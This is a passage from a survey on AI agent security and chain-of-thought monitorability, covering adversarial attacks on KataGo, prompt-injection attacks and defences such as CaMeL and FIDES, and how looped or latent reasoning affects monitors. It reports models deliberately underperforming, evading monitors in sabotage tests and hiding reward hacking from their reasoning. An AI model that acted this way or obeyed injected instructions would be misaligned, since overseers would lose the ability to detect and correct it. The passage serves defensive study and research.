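The sepsis teams failed without an attacker. An attacker chooses the agent's inputs deliberately, so a mistake that appears once in a million random tests may be one the attacker can cause every time. The agent's design determines how many of its inputs an attacker can influence.

An attacker can manipulate an end-to-end policy through its observations, by changing what the camera sees or by behaving in front of it in ways that the training data never covered. A modular agent has the same cameras, and an attacker can also target the messages between its parts. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) cites a February 2026 security advisory about the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose internal messaging lacked authentication. Someone on a nearby network could use the flaw to run their own code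 on the robot without fooling its camera. Engineers can fix a flaw like this with ordinary authentication, but that doesn't protect the camera's input, because anyone in view can affect the picture.

An LLM agent gives an attacker the most to work with, because it reads web pages, emails, files and tool results, and any of this text can influence its next action.

A system with few inputs can still be unsafe. In Go, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, yet researchers found a way to beat a superhuman program almost every time.

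### Search did not protect KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network can choose a move directly, like an end-to-end policy, but normally a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, like a planner with a world model. This world model is exact because it consists of the rules of Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network they could query but not inspect. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule limiting when it could pass, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

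A second attacker, trained against the patched version, lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and captures the group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

The table shows how often attackers of this kind won. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

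| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None, network only | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

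More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when searching ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Search probably helps so little because it compares continuations using the network's own estimates. Unless the search reaches the capture, it is choosing among positions that the network evaluates incorrectly. This problem differs from that of the planners that exploited errors in their world models, because KataGo's model of the game has no errors.

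KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a later version. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that same version, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The figures for December 2023 and later are theirs, and the 27% comes from their summary, *Beyond the Board*. The May 2024 version faced a newer attacker, so its higher figure doesn't mean the extra training made KataGo weaker. They also trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defence's computation, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Finally, they replaced the network with a vision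 transformer, a different type of image network, which also lost to ring attacks.

All these attackers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which the owner of a closed system could prevent. Limiting queries might not stop an attack, because one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

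### Keeping the planner away from the data

The hand-written rule fully stopped the one behaviour it covered because the network could not override it. The most reliable defences for LLM agents are also outside the model.

A language model receives the user's instructions and any outside text as a single stream of tokens, with no reliable marker of which part to obey. If a user asks an agent to summarize their emails, an attacker can plant an instruction in one email to forward the others to a stranger. Developers have trained models to ignore such instructions and built filters to detect them, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that persistent attackers consistently get past both. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its attacks to each defence, found that defences in the system around the model held up best.

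*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. That data goes to a reading model, which can't call tools. The planning model refers to the reading model's results by name, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the content later.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels and rules to this design. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) follows a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

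1. The planning model reads only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reading model extract Bob's address, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The reading model returns something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels this untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
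4. The interpreter checks the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, it sends the reminder. Otherwise, it asks the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the reading model has no tools. The attacker can still make the reading model return a false address. Willison's original design would send the reminder to that address, but CaMeL prompts the user first.

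This protection has gaps. A user who gets many such questions may start saying yes without reading them. The attacker could also make the reading model return the address of someone else on the trusted list, and the reminder would go to the wrong person without the user being asked.

Planning before reading also requires more preparation. The planning model has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, added a description of the output format to every tool in two benchmarks.

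### What labels can prove

Information-flow control means tracking labels on data through a program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual labels: trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. Anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A secrecy label can also list the permitted readers. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

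The strongest property that such labels can give is noninterference. Let $A(x)$ be what the agent produces from inputs $x$, and let $=_{\mathbf T}$ mean that two things agree in every part labelled trusted. Then

$$x =_{\mathbf T} x' \;\Rightarrow\; A(x) =_{\mathbf T} A(x')$$

The formula means that if only the untrusted inputs change, nothing labelled trusted changes. For example, if the recipient and amount of a payment must be trusted, no email from a stranger can alter them. The same formula with "public" in place of "trusted" means that secrets can't affect anything an outsider sees.

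*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for Microsoft's FIDES system. Explicit secrecy stops the agent from copying secrets into public places, but not from revealing them through its choices. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when the account balance is above a certain amount, the email reveals something about the balance even if it contains no figures. Full noninterference would essentially ban any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

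In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove noninterference for every program in a small language, the LLMbda calculus, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Each value carries a label, and every operation passes the labels on. They wrote the interpreter in Lean, which also checked the proofs, so the result is another verified harness.

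A language model's answers vary randomly, so the theorem compares the probabilities of results instead of single results. A program also halts when it breaks a label rule, so secrets can influence whether it finishes, but the theorem limits how much this can reveal. If the agent fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the statistical distance between what an outsider sees in the two cases is at most the average, 3%.

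Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL, which has no comparable proof. CaMeL labels a variable secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but leaving a variable unchanged can be just as revealing. For example, if a program clears a public flag when a secret balance is low, a flag that is still set reveals that the balance is high, yet it keeps its public label. The code that retries failed programs is also ordinary Python, which doesn't track labels. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and with enough retries an attacker could learn the whole secret.

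Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the LLMbda calculus has a command that relabels it as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that this command can't make the agent leak secrets. But it can let an attacker influence an action, so reviewers should check each place where the command appears.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. The table shows Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. They measured task completion without attacks and excluded attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful.

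| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label rules | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, no label rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completes few tasks under the rules because everything it does after reading an untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the planning model until it needs them. FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without rules. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o mishandled the hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

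The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack in the test. A company would have to decide for itself which data an attacker could reach.

Garby and colleagues compared their own agent with CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. These are the results with the model MiMo-v2.5:

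| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, label rules off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, label rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| LLMbda agent | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent, unable to relabel data as trusted | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

The LLMbda agent seems to give up much less for security than CaMeL does, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, which may explain part of the difference. The figures are also imprecise because there are so few tasks. The 95% interval for CaMeL with its rules enabled is about 11% to 64%.

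In these results, separate planning should stop the attack without labels in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never include. Labels matter mainly for the other 47, such as an attack that changes the recipient of a payment the user did request.

### Six patterns and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for more limited agents, because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects.

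| Pattern | How it works | Capability given up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results | Plant false data in what the actions return |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing the plan in light of the data | Alter the content of a planned email |
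| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form analysis across documents | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted results only by name | Planning based on what the data mean | Supply a false value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrive | Responding to situations the program didn't foresee | Alter the content that the program processes |
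| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Using the user's exact words in the answer | Plant text in the data that the model still reads |

An action selector leaves an attacker the least to work with, and it suits a customer service bot that only looks up orders and points people to the right settings page. It would work poorly for a research assistant, which has to decide what to do next based on what it reads. Designers can combine patterns, so the part of an agent that makes payments can be much more restricted than the part that searches the web.

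### Memory and summaries

These defences rely on the software having a record of where each piece of text came from. An agent can lose this record when it stores text and reads it again later.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, which is meant for user preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Deleting the document would not have stopped this, because the instructions were already in memory. A label could have helped only if the app had stored it with the memory and checked it in every later conversation.

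Summaries cause a similar problem. When a conversation gets too long for a model, the harness replaces the older part with a model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the harness inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

This undermines defences such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. In one test, the user stated which account should receive the rent, and a notice written by the attacker named a different one. The harness then summarised the conversation, and the user asked the agent to pay. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but those derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions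 and 59% with another.

The best summarising models flagged hidden instructions, but they rarely flagged a false account number written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that better models can't fully solve this. If a system sees only text, and not who wrote it, then

$$p_{\text{genuine}}-p_{\text{forged}}\le d$$

where the left side is the difference between its chances of accepting a genuine record and a forged one, and $d$ measures how different the two kinds of text are statistically. If the forgery looks just like a genuine record, $d$ is zero. A system that accepts 95% of genuine account numbers then accepts 95% of forged ones too.

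One solution gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent reads a summary, while the permission system gets only the user's messages, copied word for word. Each message receives a cryptographic tag when it arrives, and the software checks that no messages are missing, altered or out of order. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the agent, but can't widen its permissions. In 40 attacked runs on AgentDojo, none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

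### When the plan has to depend on the data

Some tasks can't be planned before the agent reads untrusted data. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide online and follow it. If the guide is fake, the attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in it, because the user asked the agent to follow it. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right actions depend on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

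FIDES can limit the attacker's influence by restricting what information reaches the planning model. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The reading model outputs only yes or no, and the planning model uses that output to choose whether to create the entry. An attacker can cause an unwanted calendar entry, but a yes or no can't carry instructions to do anything else. This works when the designer can list the possible choices in advance, which isn't the case for an arbitrary installation guide.

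A planning model can undo the separation by itself. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without its label rules, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model never saw the file, so it wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent, which were with GPT-5.2, also involved a file. The user asked the agent to pay the bill in the file, but the attacker had replaced its contents with a different payment request. The agent relabelled the contents as trusted, because otherwise it couldn't have paid any bill from a file. By Fei and colleagues' theorem, no one can tell a well-made forgery from the real bill by reading the text, so protection requires authenticating the file's source or having the user check the account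 before the money leaves.

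## Which designs keep an agent's reasoning readable to a monitor?

If a forged bill changes an agent's plan, or the model forms a harmful plan without any attacker, the chain of thought may mention this before the agent acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a "unique opportunity for AI safety" but warns that it may be fragile. A monitor can read only what the model writes, and some architectures let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything.

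### Why a transformer writes things down

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer converts text into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them up through a fixed stack of layers. At the top it outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom. Each layer can use the results of lower layers, including their results for earlier tokens, but not those of higher layers. A model with 48 layers therefore can't do a calculation that needs more than 48 layers in a row unless it outputs an intermediate result as text and reads it back in.

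For example, suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and that one layer can do one step. The 48-layer model needs at least 21 passes through its layers, and each of the first 20 must end in a written note. Real layers don't match steps this neatly, but the limit explains why models use a chain of thought as a scratchpad, as Hashim (2026) describes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

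The limit applies only to long reasoning. A model may need so few steps to follow a user's hint that it never has to write any of them down. The same could be true of the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied, where the patient's sex often influenced the answer but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. The limit also doesn't guarantee that what the model writes means what it appears to mean.

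### Loops and hidden states

A looped model sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write this as

$$F^{(T)}=\text{output}\circ\underbrace{\mathcal M\circ\cdots\circ\mathcal M}_{T\text{ times}}\circ\text{input}$$

where $\mathcal M$ is a stack of $L$ layers and $T$ is the number of loops. The effective depth is $L\times T$. Ouro-2.6B, a model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally uses four loops, so its effective depth is 48 × 4 = 192. If only some of the layers repeat, the effective depth is the number of fixed layers plus $T$ times the number of repeated ones.

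Loops add depth without making the model larger because they reuse the same weights, though each loop adds computation. In the 1,000-step example, a depth of 192 would reduce the intermediate notes from 20 to five. A model with a fixed number of loops still has to write a token at the end of each pass, so it can do more between notes but still needs them on a long enough task.

In latent reasoning, the model feeds the hidden state from its last layer back into its first layer without turning it into a word. It does this several times before writing its answer. Each step adds depth to the computation, as in written reasoning, but leaves no text for a monitor to read. A hidden state can also carry far more information than a word. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold up to 32,768. Researchers informally call latent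 reasoning "neuralese" when people can't reliably understand it.

### A score for monitorability

Wang and colleagues measure what a monitor can learn from written reasoning by asking a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a correct guess from the user. A second language model, the monitor, then reads the chain of thought and flags it if the reasoning shows that the model relied on the cue. The monitor shouldn't have to flag every correct answer, because the model would have got some of them right without the cue.

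Let $p_1$ be the success rate with the cue and $p_0$ the rate without it. The share of the successes with the cue that are attributable to it is at least

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

If the monitor flags a share $q$ of all the successes with the cue, the monitorability score is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{q}{R},\,1\right)$$

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with the cue and 30% without it. Then $R=0.6/0.9$, so two thirds of the successes with the cue are attributable to it. If the monitor flags half of the successes with the cue, the score is $0.5/0.667=0.75$. In 100 runs with the cue, there would be 90 successes, with 60 attributable to the cue and 45 flagged.

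The score has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect 1. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses a stricter measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

### What more loops do

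Wang and colleagues tested two models from Ouro, the only openly available family they found that both reasons well and lets the user change the number of loops. They used eight tasks. In five, the cue was the correct answer, and in the other three it was a condition the model should take into account. They also ran stress tests in which they told the model to keep the cue out of its reasoning.

Under one such instruction, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's score on three tasks:

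| Ouro-1.4B | Score, 4 loops | Score, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54% → 49% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52% → 59% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64% → 57% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

On the other five tasks, the scores barely changed. Shorter reasoning can't explain the three declines, because the model wrote slightly more with eight loops. Its accuracy didn't consistently fall either. The outputs suggested that the larger Ouro model used the cue differently with more loops. In one puzzle about matching students to book chapters, the reasoning referred to the user's guess in 22 passages with four loops, six passages with six loops, and none with eight, though the final answer was the same.

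The size of the effect is uncertain. The logic task has only 50 questions, and the model answered each one four times per condition, so one lucky run could make a useless cue seem helpful. Guan, Wang and colleagues released a filtering method meant to make such estimates less sensitive to noise (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Ouro's default is four loops, and a model trained to use eight might write differently.

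Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary ones. It applies 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. These are the scores when the instructions told the models to conceal the cue:

| Model | Similar to the looped model in | Average of eight tasks | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, looped | – | 78.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 76.9% | 70.5% |
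| Gemma-4-E4B | Parameters | 66.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Number of layers | 69.5% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Number of layers | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 75.4% | 74.5% |

The looped model was not systematically harder to monitor. But the seven models differ in their training data and abilities, which could hide an effect of the loops. Two loops is also a mild case of recurrence. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and colleagues reporting that, in one setting, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones.

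### Written and latent reasoning compared

If a model's reasoning leaves no text, a monitor can still read its hidden states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests how much of the reasoning this recovers. It starts from a Llama model with about a billion parameters and compares versions that answer directly, write out their steps, or reason in hidden states using one of two designs, CODI and SIM-CoT. In CODI, only the final answer and the state just before it guide the training. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each hidden state back into the written step it replaces.

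Latent reasoning was somewhat less accurate than written steps on school maths problems. The version with written steps solved 61.9%, the latent versions about 56%, and the version that answered directly 25.5%. On common-sense questions, the version that answered directly did best.

The monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer. Ferreira and colleagues trained all the versions to use hints so that there would be enough of these cases. They ran each question with and without the hint to find which answers it had changed, but showed the monitors only the run with the hint.

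The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's hidden states for its answer. It worked well for both written and latent reasoning. On maths problems, a monitor that read the written steps could do as well as the probe, because a hint often left a mismatch between the steps and the answer. For example, if the steps lead to 50 but the model gives the user's suggested answer of 60, the steps probably didn't produce the answer. The written steps were less useful on common-sense questions, because several explanations can support the same answer, which makes a mismatch less likely.

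Turning hidden states back into text also helped. A monitor trained on this text matched the probe on maths but not on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent.

This is encouraging for latent designs, but the experiment was easy in some ways. The maths models needed only a few steps per problem, and the researchers knew which behaviour to train the monitors to detect. An agent that works for hours could misbehave in ways nobody has collected examples of. A probe trained to detect hints would miss them, but the agent's written reasoning might still alert a person who wasn't looking for them.

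### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Loops became a public controversy in September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim recounts that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

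Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that the model uses recurrence. His figure suggests that Astra still has to write down long reasoning. It doesn't show how much Astra can work out between written steps, because a better-trained model can do more with the same depth. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Neel Nanda and Rohan Subramani in which Astra solved complex problems without a chain of thought, including some that required combining several facts.

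OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says this may largely limit the risk to tasks that need less reasoning.

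The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't just a result of Astra writing less. Length still matters in some situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a finding that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

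Another measure is controllability, or how often a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI found that the models it tested succeeded only 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%.

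OpenAI points out that its evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitors, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depended on written reasoning, lower monitorability could have caused part of that drop. If a model misbehaves 100 times, a monitor that catches 80% of cases raises 80 flags, while one that catches 40% raises 40. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should consider the limits of monitoring when interpreting an absence of observed failures.

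### Capability, architecture or training?

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability rather than to recurrent depth or direct training pressure on the reasoning. The commentary suggests pretraining data as another possible cause. The capability explanation is plausible because a better model makes fewer mistakes, so it needs to write fewer steps to recover from them.

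draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, makes a more specific argument. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Developers try to lower it, and draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning can do more without written reasoning. If so, ordinary progress makes chains of thought less necessary even without a change in architecture. draganover argues that architectural improvements such as loops can increase the effect.

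OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports parts of all three explanations. It measures two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, and training on data written by other models could both increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

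OpenAI acknowledges that these are imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can hide information may never hide it. But OpenAI concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly found from tests of models before release that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

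The capability and architecture explanations for Astra also overlap. Developers add loops to get more capability from a model of a given size, so even if capability is the direct cause, the architecture may have contributed to that capability. Separating the two would require comparing a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same training data and similar abilities. Wang and colleagues' comparison comes closest among the public experiments described here, but their models are small and were trained differently.

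Controllability is also weak evidence that loops are to blame. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reported in October that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its chain of thought better than any current model. Nobody had noticed earlier because the test didn't exist when Google released the model. Unless Gemini 3.1 Pro is also looped, a model can evidently reach high controllability without loops.

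### How training changes what models write

The clearest evidence that training can damage monitorability comes from a small Google experiment, which Cheng quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. The training put pressure on a model's visible reasoning. As it ran, signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and words about such shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

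Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Small amounts of this pressure may do little damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It investigated and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

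The effect of training on monitorability also depends on what the training rewards. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* examines how a reward for the reasoning text interacts with the reward for the final output. If writing high-scoring text also helps the model reach the right output, training reinforces useful reasoning. The paper's framework correctly predicted the effect on monitorability in two tests, one with hidden flaws in code and one with sequences of coin flips.

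Even training that rewards only correct answers has mixed effects on monitorability. Earlier work found that monitorability sometimes improves early in such training as a side effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this doesn't happen for every model and dataset, and that the diversity of the training data is critical. This variation may partly explain why OpenAI's March study found that controllability fell quickly with more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, while the November study found that reinforcement learning could raise it.

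Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an agent deletes a file in half of its runs, the outcome has one bit of uncertainty. The reasoning carries that full bit if it always makes the choice clear, and no information about the choice if it reads the same whether or not the agent deletes the file.

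Bakker and Anwar tested a method that doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reward for fooling one. They applied it to three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and the reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. With models whose reasoning was undamaged, monitors and probes got better at predicting unsafe responses.

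Text that predicts an agent's output may not explain what caused it. For example, "I will pay account B" perfectly predicts a payment to account B, but it doesn't show that the account number came from a forged email. The method therefore seems most useful for a monitor that needs to know what the agent is about to do.

### Actions, reasoning or activations

A monitor that sees only actions works with any architecture but misses a lot. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only actions and outputs does far worse. An agent that deliberately does poorly on a test gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability, and only the reasoning may show the difference. In three of Wang and colleagues' tasks, extra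 loops left the reasoning about as monitorable as before but made the actions significantly less so.

A proof about the harness holds for any model, including one that uses loops or latent reasoning. These designs matter for misbehaviour that the proof doesn't rule out, where a monitor has to judge what the agent is trying to do.

Written reasoning is still the easiest of the three to use, since a person or an ordinary language model can read it. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer chains of thought are usually more monitorable. If a small model that reasons at length can do the same job as a large one that reasons briefly, the small one may therefore be easier to monitor, though the longer reasoning takes more time and computation.

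Probes can detect information that a model leaves out of its text, but they require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't run its own probe and has to rely on the developer's. Probes also need examples of the behaviour to learn from. When Ferreira and colleagues tested their monitors on a new set of questions, performance stayed fairly good on maths but got worse on more open-ended questions, which are closer to most of the work agents do.

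## Should planners be built to be legible on purpose?

People use probes and text monitors to try to interpret agents designed mainly to perform well. Some researchers would rather make the planning legible from the start, so that an outsider can inspect it and predict what the agent will do. They disagree about which part should be legible, and in several of their designs the part that proposes actions stays opaque.

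### Five proposals

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe the most demanding approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components: a world model that describes how the agent's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a certificate. The agent may be a black box, because the verifier must approve its outputs.

The proposal grades world models from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proven to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 needs no world model, because it covers properties that hold in every possible world, such as a limit on the speed commands that software sends to a motor.

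*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which answers questions and pursues no goals. One part generates theories of cause and effect, written as sentences or formulas, and weights them by how well they explain the data. A neural network then uses the theories to estimate how probable an answer is. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that another agent's plan causes harm and block the plan if that probability is too high. It would be stricter when its estimate is uncertain. With a limit of 1%, for example, it might block a plan with an estimated risk of 0.8% if the confidence interval ran up to 2%.

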